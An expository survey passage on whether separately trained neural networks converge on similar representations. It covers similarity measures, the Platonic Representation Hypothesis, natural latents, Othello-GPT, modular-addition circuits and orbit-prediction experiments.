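The average is 0.6, but two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average here. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items. With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, it is about 0.01.

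Neighbour overlap ignores distances. With *k* = 1, these two networks agree perfectly, although the car is 10 away from the cat in A and 2 away in B. Other measures use distances or similar quantities. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of items in each network, then correlates the two lists. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) mainly compares the directions along which the items vary most.

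Researchers must also decide which transformations to allow when fitting one network's activations to another's. In a comparison of 58 trained models, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports higher similarity when the transformation can stretch and shift the activations than when it can only rotate them.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

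The best-known claim of convergence is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different data and training goals are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and a caption are like two shadows of the same event, and a network trained on either might recover something about the event itself.

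Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images in similar ways, while weak networks varied more. They then compared vision networks with language models by giving the vision networks images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar corresponded to images that the vision networks represented as similar.

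The overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two networks shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. This is still far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or reflects major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which would keep large networks from each finding a different complicated solution.

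Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. In it, events follow one another, and a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. The best such network gives observations *a* and *b* activations whose dot product is

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + constant

The logarithm measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If each has a probability of 0.1 and the pair has a probability of 0.05, the value is log 5, or about 1.6. If every event produces exactly one image and one sound, and each image or sound comes from exactly one event, then two images occur together as often as the events behind them, and so do the two corresponding sounds. Networks trained on images and on sounds would then represent the same similarities.

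Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in images, and another from models of how words occur together in text. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and they resembled the one that people perceive. But most observations don't match events one to one. The caption "a car" fits many photographs, and Huh and colleagues note that no photograph obviously conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions made language models agree better with vision networks, as one would expect if missing information were part of the problem.

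### How much agreement survives closer tests

Gröger and colleagues found that a network's size can raise its similarity scores even when its representations don't agree with another network's. When a layer has many neurons relative to the number of test items, CKA gives a positive score even for unrelated representations. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to produce a good match by chance.

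To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and recorded the best score each time. They set a threshold τ that about 5% of these scores exceeded, then rescaled the real score *s*:

*s*′ = max((*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For example, a score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.2. The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near one another, but not on the overall geometry.

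An item's nearest neighbours depend on how many items are searched. Among 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may just be another vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million. With *k* = 10, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger searches, so the size of the pool alone doesn't explain the fall.

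In a large pool, the vision network might match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make, and both are good matches. When Koepke and colleagues increased *k*, the number of neighbours compared, to 1% of the pool, the overlap was stable. Images and text therefore seem to produce the same broad categories but order the items within them differently. The original test, with ten neighbours among 1,024 items, also used about 1% of the pool.

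Better captions narrowed this gap but did not close it. In tests with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the improvement had stopped by the time captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of the agreement between vision networks when measured with CKA, which mainly reflects broad structure, but only 51 to 58% when measured with RSA, which compares the full order of distances.

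Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the trend that Huh and colleagues had found. Scores on a test of common sense still partly predicted how closely a language model aligned with vision models. Newer models scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their alignment with vision models did not rise above the level that earlier models had reached.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons mixed up two differences between measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while measures such as CKA are global and depend on distances. To separate these differences, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many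 links the networks share. In the example above, A links cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–car and car–bus. B has cat–car in place of wolf–car, so three of the four links match.

Across the same 204 pairs of models, agreement on these links generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. Under a lenient rule, where a link twice as long in one network counted half as much, the local score kept 86% of its value and the global score 83%. Under a strict rule, where a 1% difference in length cut the weight to about 0.37, both kept about 6%. Larger models also lost much of their advantage, which is more informative than the lower scores because any stricter rule lowers a score. The networks agree on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how closely.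 These tests also used 1,024 items, so they don't show that vision and language models agree on fine distinctions.

### Which concepts recur

An average similarity score doesn't identify any particular concept. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for concepts that recur among 162 vision networks. They used 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories and calculated how similar each network's activations were for every pair of photographs. They then broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One might give high weights to animals and another to red things.

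The researchers matched dimensions one to one between each pair of networks and scored each dimension by how well its matches agreed across all the networks. They adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance agreement and 1 meant perfect agreement. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with about 0.84 for repeated analyses of a single network. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near 0.

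Volunteers then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each dimension and judged what the photographs had in common. They found no recognisable theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions grouped photographs by type of object or another idea, sometimes combined with similar appearance. These judgements are better evidence of shared concepts than an overall score. But the dimensions peculiar to one network explained its similarities as well as the shared ones did, which means that much of what each network represents is not shared.

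Networks can also perform equally well while arranging the same categories differently. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes classifiers trained on photographs from ten classes. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, while a retrained version placed them between cars and horses. The final representation in these networks had only two dimensions, which leaves little room to place a class near all the classes it resembles. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

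More training doesn't always remove differences between networks' representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits after different training histories. In one experiment, their average accuracies were 98.73% and 98.69%, yet their representations still differed. In the main experiment, the measured difference averaged 0.153 after 10,000 training updates and 0.190 in a smaller set of runs that continued to 50,000. Networks that learn arithmetic can also use different algorithms for the same task.

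### Natural abstractions

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is one explanation for why separately trained networks agree even to a limited extent. Most details of a system don't affect things far away from it, and a short summary captures the information that does. A driver, for example, needs to know that the road is icy but not where each ice crystal lies. Wentworth's hypothesis is that many kinds of mind, including human minds and neural networks, will learn to use the same summaries.

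*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which one mind's concept must be available to another. A *latent* is something that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. A *natural latent* meets two conditions, which a pot of well-stirred soup illustrates. Let *X*₁ be a spoonful from the left of the pot, *X*₂ a spoonful from the right, and Λ the saltiness of the soup.

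**Mediation** means that the parts are independent once the latent is known:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

A cook who doesn't know how salty the soup is can learn about the right spoonful by tasting the left one. If she already knows the saltiness, she learns nothing more about the right spoonful by tasting the left.

**Redundancy** means that each part is enough on its own to recover the latent. In symbols, *H*(Λ | *X*ⱼ) ≤ ε for each part, where *H* is the uncertainty that remains about Λ and ε is a small number. The cook can judge the saltiness from either spoonful.

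Many other descriptions of the soup meet only one condition. "Too salty or not" is redundant, because either spoonful reveals it, but it doesn't mediate. A cook who knows only that the soup is too salty can still learn more about how salty the right spoonful is by tasting the left. A complete description of the left spoonful does mediate, since tasting that spoonful again would add nothing, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could recover that description from the right spoonful.

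Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. The two spoonfuls can share information only through the mediating latent. Saltiness can be recovered from either spoonful, so the mediating latent must contain it. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, it is therefore a function of whatever Bob uses to explain how the spoonfuls are related, even if his model is different. If both use natural latents, each latent can be calculated from the other.

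Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use a complete description of either spoonful as his latent, so Alice has the guarantee only if her concept can be recovered from each spoonful alone.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flipped 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had mostly heads or mostly tails, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

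The proof assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both parts, divide the world into those parts in the same way, and each have a latent that mediates between the parts. Natural latents also don't always exist. And the theorem doesn't show that Bob has a separate concept of saltiness, since he might store a full description of one spoonful, from which someone else could work out the saltiness. Wentworth and Lorell argue less formally that systems with limited capacity will often use natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that still mediate. The convergence argument needs this step from what a network could represent to what training makes it represent, and the step requires evidence from real networks.

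The theorem also concerns whatever data the models observe. If two networks observe only photographs, the parts might be the left and right halves of an image, and either half would reveal a blurred background. Redundancy therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts such as a blurred background.

### Other explanations for agreement

Separately trained networks might form the same concepts because they learned from the same data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can make training data completely independent at the scale of current foundation models, which are large, general-purpose networks. Many of these models learned from overlapping collections of web pages, so the similarity of their concepts is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

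Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks to test whether overlap in their data or tasks made them more similar. In one set of experiments, they varied the proportion of training examples that the two networks shared. In another, they kept the images identical and changed the task. Each image combined a shape, a digit and a colour. At one extreme, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit; at the other, both learned to name all three features. More overlap in either data or task generally made the networks more similar, and overlap in both had the strongest effect.

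Mahner and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since they found that differences in architecture, training goal and data did not explain which dimensions were universal. But they compared existing networks, most of which had learned from photographs that people took and collected. Two such collections can share no images and still contain the same kinds of object, framed in the same way.

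A shared architecture alone cannot explain the agreement, because untrained networks show almost none. It may still affect which concepts networks learn. Researchers also tend to copy designs that work and favour ones that suit existing chips. Huh and colleagues add that researchers' wish to build systems that reason like people could push networks towards human concepts, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

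Language raises a further difficulty, because people have already organised text by their own concepts. A language model's training text contains the word "dog" many thousands of times, so the model doesn't have to discover that dogs form a category. Photographs are organised in some of the same ways, since people photograph things they have words for and often put them in the centre of the picture. If images and text both inherited these categories, we would expect them to agree broadly but not on finer detail. Mahner and colleagues' test images also came from nameable categories of object, which made shared human concepts easier to detect than other shared concepts.

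One reported result is hard to explain by training methods or data files. Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of neurons in a visual area of macaques' brains. Macaques don't learn from labelled photographs, although the experimenters still chose the images. The same networks also better predicted which objects people judged similar, but this is weaker evidence because human concepts could have reached the networks through their data.

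Philosophers have also objected to inferring from agreement between networks that their representations reflect reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but denies that they converge on an underlying reality, arguing that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation. Huh and colleagues' equation partly answers this objection because it describes a representation that networks could converge on, but only in their idealised world.

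*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the *disjunction problem*, an old puzzle about what a mental state represents. If a state occurs both when someone sees a horse and when she sees a cow in the dark, it could represent "horse" or "horse, or cow in the dark", and correlations fit both readings. Two networks that made the same mistake about cows would have very similar representations, so a similarity score can't show whether they represent "horse" or "horse, or cow in the dark".

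### Shared patterns that people cannot see

Even if networks share a concept because it captures real structure, people may not have that concept. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. The researchers altered each photograph in a collection so that a trained network would assign it to a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat".

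Ilyas and colleagues faintly altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, for example taking a dog for a cat, and labeled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels. It did far better than chance, so the changes that made a dog count as a cat must have contained patterns that accompany cats in ordinary photographs. The researchers argue that different networks learn many of the same patterns, which would explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others.

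This changes what we can conclude from the dimensions that volunteers found easy to interpret, because the volunteers could see that a dimension grouped photographs of dogs but not how the network recognised the dogs. Two networks might share a human category and pick out its members by a pattern that no person can see. Such a pattern could also come from how people take and store photographs rather than from the animals, as the blurred backgrounds behind eagles do.

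### Results that would separate the explanations

Researchers could extend Li and colleagues' approach of changing one possible cause at a time to the world itself. They could build two simulated worlds with different structures, record each with two kinds of sensor, and train separate networks on the four sets of recordings. If structure in the world causes agreement, networks trained on the same world should agree even when their sensors differ. If the way people collect data causes it, networks with the same sensor should agree even when their worlds differ. If both effects appeared, the experiment would show which was larger.

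*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that networks that learn to predict the same environment converge on similar representations, within limits that depend on their architecture. Because the environment was fixed, the results don't establish whether the shared representation would change if the environment did.

Researchers could test the influence of human categories by training one network on video and another on sound that nobody had framed, selected or described, such as months of recordings from fixed stations in a forest. If both networks learned to group animals by species, neither captions nor photographers' habits could explain the similarity. If the groups appeared only after training on human text or chosen photographs, human concepts would be the better explanation.

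An even more direct test would be to train networks in two simulated worlds that differ in a single regularity. For example, a certain sound could always come before rain in one world and be unrelated to the weather in the other. If networks share a concept because it tracks that regularity, they should form a concept linking the sound to rain in the first world but not in the second, whatever their architecture.

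## Tests on worlds whose structure is already known

Researchers know the rules of a simulated world, so they can check the concepts a network forms against them. They can do the same with board games, arithmetic and the motion of planets. Looking for known structure in a network tests whether accurate prediction comes with internal parts that match what is being predicted, though it reveals nothing new about the game or the planets.

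Researchers usually discuss such tests in terms of *world models*. In much of AI, a world model is any network that forecasts how its environment will change. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use a stricter definition, in which a world model is a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them:

φ: inputs → states

In the board game Othello, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the board they produce. Different lists can lead to the same board, and a network that has learned this world model should treat those lists alike. For a planet and its sun, the state is their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network can forecast well without having the world model in this sense if some other summary of the input gives the same forecasts.

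### A board recovered from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board, and a single move can change many of those colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, and the model was trained to predict the next square. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are filled at the start. The researchers did not give it the rules or tell it that the words were places on a grid.

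On games outside the training set, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of particular games doesn't explain this, because another copy trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with an extra layer of neurons had an error of only 1.7% at the network layer where they did best, or about one wrong square per board. On the untrained copy, their error was about 26%, which suggests that their accuracy on the trained network didn't come from computing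 the board themselves from traces of the moves.

To test whether the network used this board, the researchers edited it by adjusting the activations, without changing the weights, until the probe's output changed for one square, such as from a white disc on E6 to a black one. A single edit could fail because the next layer also used unedited activations from earlier moves and could restore the original colour, so they repeated the edit in each later layer.

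They then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so the network must have been applying something like the rules to the edited position.

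Li and colleagues' linear probes seem to have done poorly partly because the labels gave each disc's colour rather than whether it belonged to the player about to move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the same network does represent the board linearly, and Vafa and colleagues note that the result depends on whether the labels swap the colours according to whose turn it is. Suppose a direction has the value 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A black disc then gives 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so a linear probe for "black" fails where a probe for "mine" succeeds.

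In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They report that they matched the models' features to the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and that the features were very similar across models.

Later tests suggest that the board is less complete than these figures imply. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on Othello moves and then *fine-tuned* them, or trained them further, to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, the moves it allowed often matched the legal moves on the true board. They concluded that a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to determine which moves are legal. This would make sense for a transformer, which has access to the whole list of moves at every step and so never has to carry a full board from one move to the next.

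In another test, the researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the networks on 100 labelled examples. A network that organises its inputs by board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703 and an untrained one 0.708, so learning to predict moves had not helped. The trained transformer also tended to confuse different boards when they allowed the same next moves. But its training did help it answer a more natural question, which colour had more discs on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained transformer.

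Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis that described Othello-GPT's calculations as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many small rules that each cover some situations. Li and colleagues' edits are compatible with that description. The edits are strong evidence that the network uses the colours of particular squares to choose legal moves, but they do not show how it works out those colours, or that it would rely on the board for anything else.

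### Addition on a circle

Arithmetic allows a more exact comparison, because researchers can write down every step of a correct method. On a 12-hour clock, nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on the same kind of sum. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes their task as using 113 numbers instead of 12. The network received the two numbers as arbitrary symbols and had to give the answer.

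Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. These add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn of 360 degrees plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. For 5 these are −0.87 and 0.5, and for 9 they are 0 and −1. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out, the network then combines them by two rules from trigonometry:

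cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87

These are the coordinates of 60 degrees. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate as cos(*x* + *y* − *z*), where *z* is the candidate's angle. The right answer, 2, scores cos 0 = 1. Its neighbour 3 is 30 degrees away and scores 0.87, while 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

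With 113 numbers, neighbours on the circle are only about 3.2 degrees apart, so an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998. To separate the right answer more clearly from the wrong ones, the network uses several circles at once, each with a different step size between consecutive numbers. Suppose that consecutive numbers on a second circle are 20 places apart instead of one. The answer that is wrong by one is then about 64 degrees from the right one and scores 0.44. Another wrong answer, 17 away from the right one, scores 0.998 on the second circle but 0.59 on the first. Only the right answer scores 1 on both. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight such circles in a network.

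Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and activations, and by removing parts of the calculation that belonged to particular circles, so their evidence covers the intermediate steps as well as the answers. The account also explained *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has fitted its training examples. They found that the network first memorised the training sums, then gradually developed the circular method, and finally lost the memorised answers. The method had therefore been forming for some time before accuracy on new sums jumped.

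Similar networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who named the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found the "clock" and discovered another, which they named the "pizza". They also found that a network can contain several algorithms in parallel.

The pizza method starts from the midpoint of the two numbers' points on the circle. For 5 and 9, that midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, as before. Unlike the clock method, the pizza method doesn't work on a circle where the two points are opposite each other, as they are for 3 and 9. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so the network must rely on its other circles for that sum.

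The algorithm a network learns depends on details unrelated to addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* cites earlier findings that changing the training settings changed the mechanism, and that simple networks without attention used many more circles than transformers did. The paper itself claims that one abstract algorithm unites these mechanisms. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can use algorithms that don't need the trigonometric rules.

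The clock and the pizza both place the numbers on circles, which matches the task because the sums wrap around. They use the circles differently, but both give correct answers. Someone who had studied only one of these networks could have learned that the sums are cyclic, but would have been wrong to conclude that addition must work by combining two rotations.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

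In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This allowed astronomers to predict where planets would be, but not to explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the sun and each planet:

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law applies to many problems besides planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits as Kepler did would also learn Newton's law.

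Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word, so that a transformer with 109 million parameters could learn to predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not been trained on.

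To test whether the network had learned the law, Vafa and colleagues used an *inductive bias probe*. A few examples are always consistent with many patterns, so any learning method must favour some patterns over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. If training on orbits had given the network Newton's world model, then after fine-tuning on a few examples of a new quantity that depends on the state, its predictions for new cases should also depend on the state. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the network on 100 examples each. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

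They also tested the network's predictions of force directly. They fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have worked out the force from positions alone. The researchers therefore included two true values from every test orbit in the training data, which left distance as the only thing that changed along the orbit.

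Finally, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the technique to BACON, a program from the early days of AI that rediscovered forms of known scientific laws. Vafa and colleagues looked for a formula that related the network's predicted forces to the true masses and distances. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. Two of them were

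*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

*F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

The first and two of the other three don't include distance at all. As a check, the researchers applied the same search to a simple method that had the true state and based each prediction on the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so it could find the law when the predictions followed it.

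Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network used different rules for different data instead of one law. They inferred this from its predictions after fine-tuning and did not identify the rules inside it. In a small additional test, they gave three language models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions along an orbit and 10 of 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor, although their training text must have contained Newton's law many times.

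Posner and colleagues cite the orbit experiment in arguing for changes to how networks are trained, and they call it the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. In two replies from 2026, researchers question how much the experiment shows.

### Did the test change the network?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may destroy the knowledge it is meant to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size. They froze its weights and trained a linear probe to read the force from a late layer. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated with it at only 0.05.

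Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers so much that their activations no longer resembled the original ones, with CKA similarity below 0.2. It weakened the information about speed and distance, but not about mass. The fine-tuning data included only stars of one mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range. Internò and colleagues argue that such narrow data led the network to discard information it no longer needed.

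Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of an exploding star, several networks predicted the next state badly, and the energy estimates from frozen probes had correlations of at most about 0.2 with the true values. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, presumably because the network had learned about energy during the test.

These results are a good reason not to treat Vafa and colleagues' formulas as a description of the original network, but they are weaker evidence that the network had learned Newton's law. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to their probe's readings, they got 1/*r*² plus a leftover term that depended on distance and the star's mass. They acknowledge that this is only an approximation. A linear probe on the raw positions reached a correlation of only 0.45, so the network's layers had made the force easier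 to read. But probing the layers doesn't show that the network used the force to predict positions, or that it would rely on the force for a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed to learn the law and look for the cause in its design. Each of the 7,000 bins began with its own random list of numbers, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Training only partly corrected this. A linear probe on the lists learned by Vafa and colleagues' network accounted for about 86% of the variation in true position, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network can't calculate an inverse-square law precisely from a rough measure of distance.

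Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the positions during training largely prevented this. The network then predicted orbits well, but what it represented depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

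The reason is in the equation of motion. Over a short interval Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*) Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term adds the bend due to the planet's acceleration **a**, which is the force divided by its mass. A network given only two positions needs the acceleration to predict the next one, but a network given 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

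Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that a network can lack Newton's concept and still have formed another true one. The orbits in the data really are ellipses, and a researcher who didn't know this could have learned it from the network with 100 positions. The experiment doesn't show that Vafa and colleagues' network fitted ellipses, because the two networks received their data in different forms. Liu and colleagues' task was also easier than the original one, because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass. If the suns had differed in mass, two positions would not have been enough to determine the next, since a heavier sun bends the path more.

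### Newton's law from a network

Some researchers had already recovered the law of gravitation from a network trained on real orbits. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used NASA's records of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained on 30 years of data, with positions and velocities every half hour. Their network was a *graph network*, in which each body is a point and a line joins every pair of points. A small neural network takes the displacement between two bodies *i* and *j* and produces a list of three numbers, **e**ᵢⱼ. The model then predicts each body's acceleration as

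**a**ᵢ = (1/*v*ᵢ) Σⱼ **e**ᵢⱼ

where *v*ᵢ is a number for each body that the network also learns. Training reduced the error in the accelerations, and the researchers supplied neither the masses nor a formula for the force.

The researchers then applied symbolic regression to the small network alone, using 500 examples of its inputs and outputs. The search raises a formula's score for greater accuracy and lowers it for each added term or operation. The best formula it found was Newton's law of gravitation. When the researchers estimated the values of *v* again with this formula in place of the network, the estimates matched the true relative masses almost perfectly. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network had.

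Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a lot, and argue that no one can discover a theory without some assumptions. The network received only the displacements between bodies, so the law it learned could not depend on where the solar system is. Randomly rotating the data discouraged it from learning a law that favors any direction. Setting **e**ⱼᵢ equal to −**e**ᵢⱼ imposes Newton's third law (two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other), and dividing by *v*ᵢ imposes his second law (acceleration is force divided by mass).

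Another choice probably helped too. Because the distances and forces varied so widely, the researchers gave the network the logarithm of the distance and had it produce the logarithm of the force. On that scale the law of gravitation is a straight line:

log *F* = log *m*₁ + log *m*₂ − 2 log *r* + constant

A straight line is about the easiest relation for a network to learn, and it is also more reliable than a curve for a distance outside the training data.

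The design also let researchers know which numbers in the network to examine. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier stage of this work, explains that parts of the graph network correspond by construction to forces and to their addition. Because the designers had supplied the concept of a force, the network had to learn only the force law, which is how those numbers depend on mass and distance.

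The method can also find formulas that people don't already know. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that an earlier version used a detailed simulation of dark matter to produce a new formula that predicts how concentrated the dark matter is from the mass of nearby structures. Unlike with the law of gravitation, there was no accepted answer to check this formula against.

### What separates the successes from the failure

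The orbit network had plenty of data and made very accurate predictions, so neither a lack of data nor poor accuracy can explain why it didn't acquire Newton's law. A better explanation is that it didn't need the law, because a network that has many past positions of a planet can continue the curve without calculating a force. When Liu and colleagues took most of those positions away, the network had to calculate the force, and their probes found it. By contrast, as far as anyone knows, an Othello network can't choose legal moves reliably without the colours of at least some discs. Modular addition fits the same pattern, because a network can memorise the training sums but needs a general method for the rest.

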